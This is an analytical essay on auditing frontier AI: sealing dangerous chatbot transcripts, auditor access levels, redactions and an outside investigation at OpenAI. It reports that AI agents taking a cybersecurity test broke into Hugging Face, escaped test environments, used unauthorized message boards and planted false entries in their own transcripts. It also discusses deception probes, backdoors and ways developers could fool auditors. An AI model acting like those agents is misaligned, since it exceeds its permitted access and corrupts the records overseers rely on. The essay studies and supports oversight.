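In January 2021 the federal judiciary announced an apparent breach of CM/ECF, which it had discovered while investigating SolarWinds, a company whose software Russian hackers had used to enter many government networks. In 2022 Jerrold Nadler, then chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, said that three hostile foreign actors had attacked the courts' system in a breach that began in early 2020. In August 2025 the judiciary acknowledged more attacks, which it called sophisticated and persistent. *The New York Times* reported that investigators had found evidence that Russia was at least partly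 responsible.

Foreign governments were probably looking for informants and secret investigations, but a thief who copies sealed files in bulk also takes any chatbot transcripts among them. A foreign intelligence service may have little use for instructions it could work out itself, but less capable people could use them if the service sold or published them.

### Paper filing for highly sensitive documents

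After the 2021 breach, federal courts created special procedures for *highly sensitive documents*. The details vary by court, but typically a lawyer first asks the judge to use the procedure and explains why ordinary sealing is inadequate. If the judge agrees, the lawyer delivers the document on paper or on a secure drive, and gives the other side a copy without using the electronic filing system. The clerk locks up the paper or stores the file on a computer with no network connection. The public docket shows that the document exists, but its contents are not stored in the filing system.

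The procedures cover unclassified material that could do serious damage if the wrong people obtained it. Typical examples are filings about national security or cyber investigations, and trade secrets or source code whose exposure could have national or international consequences. Courts have stressed that most sealed documents do not qualify.

A transcript with accurate, usable instructions for a pathogen or a powerful explosive should qualify for sealing, because the danger to the public is severe and the text remains useful for years. The conversation about a shopping mall and most of the Tumbler Ridge logs would not qualify. Advice on repairing a gun is harder to decide, because manuals and online videos already cover much of it. A judge could decide better from a neutral expert's grade of the text's accuracy and added danger than from the word "weapon" in a motion.

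With paper filings, lawyers have to travel or wait for a courier, nobody can search the text, and an appeals court needs another secure copy. If all 41 Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs filed their own copies, the clerk would have to guard dozens of envelopes, any of which could go missing. It would be safer to file one copy and have each lawyer cite its message numbers.

The procedure also protects only the document the clerk receives. A lawyer may have drafted the motion on an ordinary office computer, and a court reporter may store a transcript of the sealed hearing online. A draft opinion that quotes the instructions can leak them if a clerk saves it on the court's network. A judge who grants this protection should extend it to drafts, hearing transcripts and the law firms' copies, and should leave the technical details out of the public opinion.

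## Deciding how much of a model an auditor needs to see

An auditor usually wants to know what a model might write next and has to work with the model itself to find out, whereas a court can lock away an existing dangerous transcript. The auditor and the developer must therefore agree beforehand on what the auditor may see and do. With too little access, the audit may miss a danger, but each extra permission gives an outsider another chance to lose or steal something valuable.

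### Access, information and time

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the word. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a definition. They treat access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed separately, then combine them into access levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
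|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Questions and answers; the model's written reasoning; versions without refusal training; safety filters switched on or off | Probabilities of the words in an answer; control over how the model picks words; further training on the auditor's own data | All activations, logits and gradients; further training towards any goal the auditor specifies; direct access to the filters |
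| Information | The developer's standing instructions to the model; risky topics in the training data; a list of safeguards and how well they work | Tool and data settings; detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests | Full internal test reports; a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

*Gradients* are numbers that show how a small change to a model's input or weights would change its output.

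AL1 is black-box access, but it gives an auditor more than an ordinary customer account does. An auditor who can question a version without refusal training can tell whether a model that refuses dangerous requests would otherwise be able to fulfill them. Audits have often fallen short of AL1. For example, outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading developers, but wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

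They also argue that one kind of access can't replace another. A backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find by asking the model questions, even for an auditor who has all the training data. But they allow some substitution. For example, a developer that can't give an auditor more time could instead provide the model's word probabilities, which produce steadier results from fewer questions.

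### How much confidence an audit provides

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published the same month, starts from how sure the auditor needs to be and proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of a whole company.

| Level | Length and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access plus logits; a few internal documents | The auditor found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Any deliberate concealment |
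| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to every model; continuous monitoring | The company has not secretly trained a model above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion |
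| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and hardware checks | The company kept to the agreed limits, even assuming it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Neither was feasible in January 2026, but according to the paper, AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 if developers and others invested soon.

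AL2 and AAL-2 are easy to confuse. AL2 describes what one auditor receives for one model, while AAL-2 describes how far readers can trust a finding about a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* also includes logits at its lowest level, but AL1 does not.

Deep access to one model also doesn't replace a review of the whole company. An auditor with AL3 access to a public chatbot might learn nothing about a more dangerous model that only the company's staff use.

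### The case against black-box audits

In early 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models relied mainly on black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that such access could not support strong conclusions. Auditors can prove that a model sometimes fails by querying it, but no finite number of good answers proves that it never will.

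White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently. Gradients indicate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer. Prompts found this way often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to try them. An auditor who can train the model further can also check whether a harmful ability remains after the developer has taught the model to refuse.

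Casper and colleagues also describe an auditor who suspects that a chatbot flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Sample conversations can show only whether it did so in those conversations. But the auditor could also train software to detect, from the chatbot's activations, whether a user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the software cannot tell, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt its answers, because the activations seem not to contain the information it would need to do so.

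The auditor can do all of this without a copy of the weights. Under what the paper calls "de facto white-box" access, the auditor sends analyses to the developer's computers and receives the results. Deciding which results are safe to return is difficult, because someone could use certain combinations of weights and activations to reconstruct the weights. The paper left the design of such a system as an open research problem.

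*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, argues that every audit needs at least black-box access. Such access works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper also says that black-box results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, but this assumes that the developer passes on the system's real answers.

### What more access buys

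In November 2026 Goyal, Cen and colleagues tested how much access matters by simulating three kinds of audit in which a small neural network, called a *probe*, acted as the auditor. They varied the probe's access to the model, the amount of data it received and its computing power, measured by the probe's size. At the lowest level of access the probe received only the model's output. Higher levels gave it logits or word probabilities, then activations from one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output.

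The first audit measured fairness. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that make yes-or-no predictions, and had the probe estimate how differently each one treated two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

The probe was given the classifier's responses to between 4 and 100 queries. More queries reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was fairly large. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries could largely replace deeper access here because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, which an auditor can estimate by sending more queries.

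In the second audit, the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the classifier's response to a different query. The probe had to detect this in a set of 1,500 classifiers. The researchers scored the probe by the chance that it rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

A probe given only the model's yes-or-no output scored about 0.50, however much data or computing power it had. Access to the logits raised the average score by 0.08. Adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Even with full access, the average score was only about 0.69, so a dishonest developer would often have escaped detection. A chatbot's paragraph carries more information than a yes or no, so auditors of chatbots may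 do somewhat better.

The third audit looked for lies told by four openly available language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probe learned from 100 to 3,000 conversations labeled as honest or not. With 3,000 conversations but no activations, it scored 0.90 on average. With 100 conversations and activations from a single layer, it scored 0.92, so thirty times as much data almost made up for the lack of activations. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, it scored 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

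Mistral was an exception, because more data made up for the missing activations. A probe that read only the text also performed differently across models, scoring 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. If a regulator based an access rule on tests of one model, the rule could easily be wrong for another.

The high scores also depended on the kind of lie. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the researchers tried the probes on new kinds of lies. On one kind, in which the model gives a different answer under pressure, the probe for Llama scored 0.49, no better than guessing. More data and deeper access sometimes made these results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned to recognize lying on instruction. An expert witness would mislead a jury by citing the 0.99 without mentioning the 0.67.

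These results narrow the 2024 argument for white-box access more than they refute it. Goyal and colleagues used probes that read activations, but did not test gradients, further training or access to the weights, which are central to Casper and colleagues' case. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment on a model given a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only ask the model questions did not. The claim that different kinds of access can't replace each other looks too strong for fairness audits, but it fits the test for cheating well.

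### What more access puts at risk

The fullest public account of the risks comes from a task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of leading AI developers, through three online workshops in late 2025 and individual consultations. Google supported the project, and the report says its views are not necessarily Google's. The report argues against blanket restrictions, even though a developer might benefit from making outside access look dangerous.

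The report's agreement with the other two frameworks is not independent confirmation. The report uses the access levels AL1 to AL3, and at least five people named in its acknowledgments, including Markus Anderljung and Robert Trager, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

The task force identified seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of the methods used to build it
- tampering with the model
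- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- stolen passwords or other credentials
- access that stays open after the audit ends

A matrix rates how much different kinds of access contribute to these risks and to the use of a model to cause harm. The report's summary counts six kinds of access, but the printed matrix has eight rows. The kinds range from asking questions to entering the computing infrastructure. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, and an attacker would find the harm much harder to cause without it. A "low" rating means the access contributes only indirectly.

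The risk that an evaluator could reconstruct the developer's methods by asking the model questions is rated low. The evaluator could map what the model does well and badly, but the answers reveal little about how the developer collected the training data or taught the model to refuse. The developer can reduce the remaining risk by limiting the evaluator's connection to what the task requires and checking the questions for odd patterns. The risk of theft is rated medium, because someone who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation of the model.

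Reading the model's internals is rated a high theft risk because an evaluator who can open the weight files might copy them and run the model anywhere. Suggested controls include screening staff, logging every session, and using sealed hardware or a system that blocks exports.

But that row of the matrix covers both weights and activations, which carry very different risks. In the lie-detection experiment, the researchers averaged one layer's activations over each reply and compressed the result to 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, the compressed activations for 3,000 replies take up about 1.5 megabytes, while the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes. The activations could still reveal something about the model's design, but a file that small cannot contain the model. A developer should not cite the high rating as a reason to refuse an auditor compressed activations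 from one layer.

The ratings are expert judgements, not measured frequencies, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Developers disclose few incidents, so outsiders cannot know how often an evaluator's access has led to a theft.

### How LLaMA leaked

Meta's LLaMA leak is still the standard warning against giving outsiders a copy of a model. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on February 24, presented the 65-billion-weight model as a tool for researchers without large computers. Meta approved applicants case by case and let them download the weights, according to CyberScoop. In early March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Someone also proposed adding a link to the leaked files to Meta's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

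In a June letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, U.S. senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what technical safeguards it had used to stop the model from spreading. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an online connection or in a restricted environment on its own systems.

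Those alternatives matter because vetting controls who receives a copy but not what happens to it afterwards. Suppose each approved researcher has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights, carelessly or deliberately. With 200 researchers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87 percent. With three auditors, it is about 3 percent. Better vetting would lower both figures, but keeping the weights on the developer's computers also protects against an approved person who turns out to be careless.

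The LLaMA case is weaker evidence about how auditors behave. Meta was distributing a research tool, not commissioning an audit, and it described the launch as "publicly releasing" the model. Hawley and Blumenthal pointed out that Meta called the model's spread a leak even though its chief AI scientist had said open models were key to Meta's commercial success. A company that saw the weights as its most valuable secret would probably have guarded them better.

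### Choosing the least access that answers the question

Suppose a developer says that its chatbot, with every safeguard on, gives usable instructions for making an explosive in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. An auditor agrees to check whether this holds for 300 prompts that the developer has not seen.

The auditor can answer that question with black-box access and enough data. Trying each prompt ten times gives 3,000 attempts. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no usable answers would be at most 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5 percent. Finding none would therefore support the developer's claim at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If one usable answer appeared, the auditor would need about 4,700 attempts in total, with no more usable answers, to reach the same confidence.

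The auditor also needs to know the chatbot's version and settings, and to be told about any change during the test. If an explosives expert spends two minutes on each answer, 3,000 answers take 100 hours, or twelve and a half working days. One expert can finish within 20 business days, but the auditor would need to hire more to finish in one week.

Deeper access would add little here. Logits could show that the chatbot was likely to begin an answer, but not whether the finished instructions would work. Activations have the same drawback as in the fairness audit, because the question is how often an output occurs. The auditor doesn't even need the access AL1 provides to a version without refusal training, since the claim is about the chatbot with its safeguards on.

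The developer could still cheat by recognizing the auditor's account and sending its questions to a more cautious version of the chatbot. The manipulation experiment suggests that the answers alone might not reveal this. The auditor could check without seeing the chatbot's internals if its contract let it send a random share of the prompts from ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't identify. If those accounts received more usable answers than the auditor's own account, the auditor would have reason to suspect a switch. The developer's monitoring might ban some of the customer accounts, and the auditor should record those bans because they are one of the safeguards.

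An auditor would need more access to check a broader claim. If the developer said that nobody could get such instructions out of the chatbot, the auditor would need gradients to search for unusual prompts, preferably through a system that keeps the weights on the developer's computers. If the developer said that even a stolen copy would be harmless, the auditor would have to train the model further and see whether the knowledge came back. A developer that refuses this access can still have the narrow claim audited, but the auditor should not endorse the broader ones.

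## Admitting auditors and inspectors to the company's premises

An outside auditor who needs internal records, staff interviews or an unreleased model usually has to visit the company. Lawyers in a court-ordered inspection room can go back to the judge if the company obstructs them. An invited auditor has only an agreement with the company, under which the company may limit the questions, choose the records and remove passages from the published findings.

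The best-documented visit of this kind took place in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI admitted two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

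### Six days at OpenAI

| | Terms and access |
|---|---|
| Investigators | Three |
| Time on site | Six days in three visits, between July 29 and August 16 |
| Period under investigation | June 26 to July 13 |
| Questions | Seven, fixed in advance |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning; more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent one another |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
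| Main model involved | No access |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

The investigators agreed to find out which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior. Everything else was out of scope, including how training had produced the behavior and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

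The credits alone were worth about as much as *Frontier AI Auditing* expected a whole limited audit to cost. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the average transcript had five million tokens, running twelve searches over 1,300 transcripts, as the investigators eventually did, would take more than 32 hours at the original limit and about three and a quarter hours at the higher one. The original limit could have made the work impossible on a two-day visit.

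OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It first provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for broader data. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators checked for missing transcripts. They drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the matching transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity.

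For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It had chosen them with a search simple enough for the investigators to understand and assess. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to a specific action and believed that agents in the collection had produced six more. They concluded that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the main message board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because with one miss in 100, agents outside the collection could have written up to 4.7 percent of the messages, at the 95 percent confidence level. Agents that communicated only elsewhere would also not appear in the sample.

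If the investigators had left after two days, as planned, their report would have covered less than a third of the relevant activity, and they would not have known how much was missing. The company may not have hidden anything, since its own staff were still working out what had happened. But before accepting any collection of records, an auditor should insist on checking that it is complete, using a sample from a source the company has not already filtered.

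### Showing readers where the redactions are

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, which could have made the report impossible to assess. The investigators reduced that risk by showing readers where OpenAI had removed information.

According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on a description of each important removal. If they had failed to agree on one, the investigators would have had to disclose in the statement that something important was missing. Readers can therefore infer that the report has no important unmarked gaps, as long as the investigators judged importance well and were free to write the statement honestly. The statement doesn't cover evidence that OpenAI never showed them. METR had used the same kind of statement in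 its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

OpenAI limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, marking the paraphrases with curly braces and any part whose meaning they were unsure of with angle brackets. Readers can learn from a paraphrase roughly what an agent was considering, but they can't check the interpretation. In one paraphrased passage, an agent prefers an option because it would be "less suspicious". An AI tool that reviewed the passage interpreted this as meaning less suspicious to an automatic filter rather than to a person. Readers would need the agent's exact words to judge for themselves, and a court deciding whether an agent had deceived people would need them even more.

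Because of the limit, the investigators also left out one passage. It was not among the thirty they had selected, and they did not understand it well enough to paraphrase it.

Short notes in the text mark other removals, usually citing intellectual property. One note concerns an estimate of how much of the agents' activity was missing because their workspaces had restarted. The investigators first calculated 7.5 percent, then concluded that the real figure was around 3 to 4 percent. OpenAI removed their reasons for lowering the estimate. Readers still know both figures, so a cautious reader can use 7.5 percent. A note saying only that OpenAI had removed "some details of the method" would have been much less useful.

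None of these devices shows how OpenAI influenced the wording. The company also gave feedback on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, which led the investigators to make changes. Those edits may well have improved the report, but readers can't see them. A company and its auditors could keep a record of such feedback and let a neutral person compare the drafts, without publishing any secrets they contain.

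### Criticism of the investigation

Goyal and colleagues pointed out that this was the only external investigation of the break-in. They objected to the brief visit, the narrow scope, the lack of access to the main model and OpenAI's power to redact. They also noted that SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, did not require the incident to be reported. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow and centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation.

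Lack of access to the model seriously limited the investigators, who could not change the instructions or the test and see whether the agents behaved the same way again. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on this model, which OpenAI had built for research and had not intended to release. OpenAI said that after the incident it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution while the company was still working out what had gone wrong.

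METR had asked for much more in a proposal it published the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behavior. In a deeper investigation, investigators would also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behavior changed. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

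At OpenAI the investigators got the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts. From these they could reconstruct what the agents did and much of the reasoning they wrote down, but not which part of the training was responsible. The agreed dates also excluded important evidence. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May, and that a compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. Because the investigation stopped at July 13, the public can't learn from it whether the break-in at Hugging Face was typical.

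Wijk and colleagues had disclosed these limits in August, three months before Goyal and colleagues published their criticism. They wrote that OpenAI had been forthcoming, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and set an "excellent precedent" by bringing in outsiders while its own investigation was under way. They also acknowledged that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. These concerns affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

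They deserve credit for admitting this problem, which marked redactions can't solve. Curly braces show where text was redacted, but not where an investigator softened a sentence to keep the next company willing to cooperate. But nobody had forced OpenAI to admit any outsiders, so tougher terms might have meant no investigation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, as saying that the industry needs rules "enforced uniformly and fairly". If every developer had to admit investigators, none of them could punish a blunt report by refusing the next visit.

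### Records written by the agents under investigation

Agents had put false entries into at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, a weakness unrelated to redaction. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. But their search missed some false entries they already knew about, and they could not rule out better-hidden ones. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity.

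Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the side offering a computer record in a lawsuit must show that the record is what that side claims it is. One way is to show that the system that made the record produces accurate results. This is difficult if the agent whose conduct is in dispute could alter the record. The best protection is a second log on a machine that the agents can't reach, but the developer would have to set it up before anything goes wrong.

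Without a second log, examiners can check a sample against an outside source. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from clues such as a clock reading that an agent happened to see. OpenAI then retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. In a larger test, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times and tried to predict each one from the others. Of these predictions, 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Such estimates are good enough for a general timeline, but if a case depended on whether an agent acted before or after an engineer's warning, a lawyer should ask for the exact time of that action.

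The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the evidence, because three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days. Their AI agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators' agents also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, so their summaries may make the attackers' conduct look more innocent than it was.

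The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the investigators did not believe the model had deceived them, but could not confirm this. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned that relying on AI could weaken their investigation.

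The investigators were right that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI, but they could have reduced the conflict of interest by having a different developer's model repeat the most important searches. OpenAI would not accept its transcripts being sent to a competitor, so the second model should be an openly available one that runs on computers inside the building. It would probably be less capable and would make its own mistakes, but where the two models' results differed, the investigators would know which passages to read themselves.

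### Evaluators who stay in the building

Investigators who come in for a short visit after something has gone wrong spend much of their time learning where the records are. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. These *embedded evaluators* would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

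On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The company said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. It said evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR can publish its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them.

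METR published its first large assessment under this arrangement on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said they would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

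Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some removals were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

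Readers learn from this that METR had evidence for its estimate, but they can't judge how good the evidence was. METR acknowledged that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, which is a good reason for other experts to see it. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the full version. It could also agree to release the removed passages after a fixed period, because figures for computing power soon lose their commercial value.

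An outsider who reads both versions of a document can tell whether the redactions mislead the public. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version Anthropic put the central estimate only just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to two. METR had done similar work in a 2025 pilot, reading redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and commenting on the redactions.

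The formal terms of an audit don't predict how much a company will remove from the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic block publication, but the company removed nothing.

| Work | Company's power over the text | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | Could remove non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Technical details, and verbatim reasoning beyond thirty excerpts |
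| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment analysis, October 2026 | Could block publication or remove any part | Nothing |
| METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Could remove non-public information, but not hide that it had done so | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could reveal fewer secrets than colleagues who had spent eleven weeks with the company's data. A regulator that ranked companies by the number of redactions would therefore penalize those that gave auditors the most access.

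SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that embedding METR at Anthropic would not provide real oversight. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also objected that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time.

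The objection about authority is the strongest. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors, so Amodei's comparison doesn't fit an arrangement that Anthropic can end. A ban on owning shares also doesn't address friendships. But Gyges wrote before METR had published any results from the new arrangement, and some of those results were unwelcome. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

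Embedding also concentrates knowledge in a few organizations. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed the importance of repeatable tests as well as access. Other researchers can't easily repeat an assessment that depends on eleven weeks of private data. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators who see a great deal with a larger group of outsiders who see less but are more independent. A regulator could use both groups, having the embedded evaluators supply harmless summary data so that the outsiders can check their conclusions.

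Evaluators who hold a company's secrets also become targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that let them use public AI models at its expense. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. The risk of theft is a good reason for evaluators to leave the most dangerous material on the developer's equipment. But the developer could then read the evaluators' working notes, unless the agreement forbids it and an independent party checks the access logs.

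### Inspection under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose AI model to provide its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself and require access through an online connection or other technical means, including access to source code. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse access or supply misleading information up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

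These powers would have changed the dispute over OpenAI's incomplete records. In early August, OpenAI told METR and Redwood's investigators that assembling all the records they wanted would take substantial extra time, and they agreed to continue without the full set. The Commission could have set a deadline and fined the company for missing it or supplying an incomplete answer. But neither article gives officials a right to enter a company's offices. The investigators learned a good deal at OpenAI's offices by talking to the people who had collected the data.

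The Act allows the Commission to appoint experts to carry out an evaluation, provided they have scientific or technical expertise in AI and are independent of any AI provider. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts their computing credits and has acknowledged that it needs good relations with them. The Commission would have to decide whether METR is independent enough. Article 92 requires the Commission to adopt detailed procedural rules for evaluations, including how it chooses these experts. A strict independence rule would exclude many of the people who know the models best, so the Commission might do better to appoint mixed teams and publish each member's ties to the industry.

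Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act, including the appointed experts, to keep information confidential. They must protect trade secrets and source code, as well as public and national security. American protective orders usually don't include public and national security as a ground for secrecy, so the Act is better suited to protecting a transcript that contains instructions for a weapon. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it against attack, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

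None of the three articles requires the Commission to publish its findings. A journalist could request an evaluation under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission could withhold it to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favored disclosure. If release would harm public security, the Commission would have to withhold it regardless of the public interest in disclosure. The public could therefore learn less from a compulsory inspection than it did from the investigation at OpenAI. The Commission could avoid this by publishing a summary with the kinds of redaction notices METR uses.

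The Commission may soon test these powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach, The Next Web reported in October. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could examine GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public and ran about 5 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, but might have no access to the research model that ran the rest.

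### Government evaluators in American companies

In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). These evaluators would have the legal backing that METR lacks at Anthropic. Even if Congress passed the draft, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. The statute is written for officers and employees, so a bill that relied on outside experts should explicitly extend the prohibition to them.

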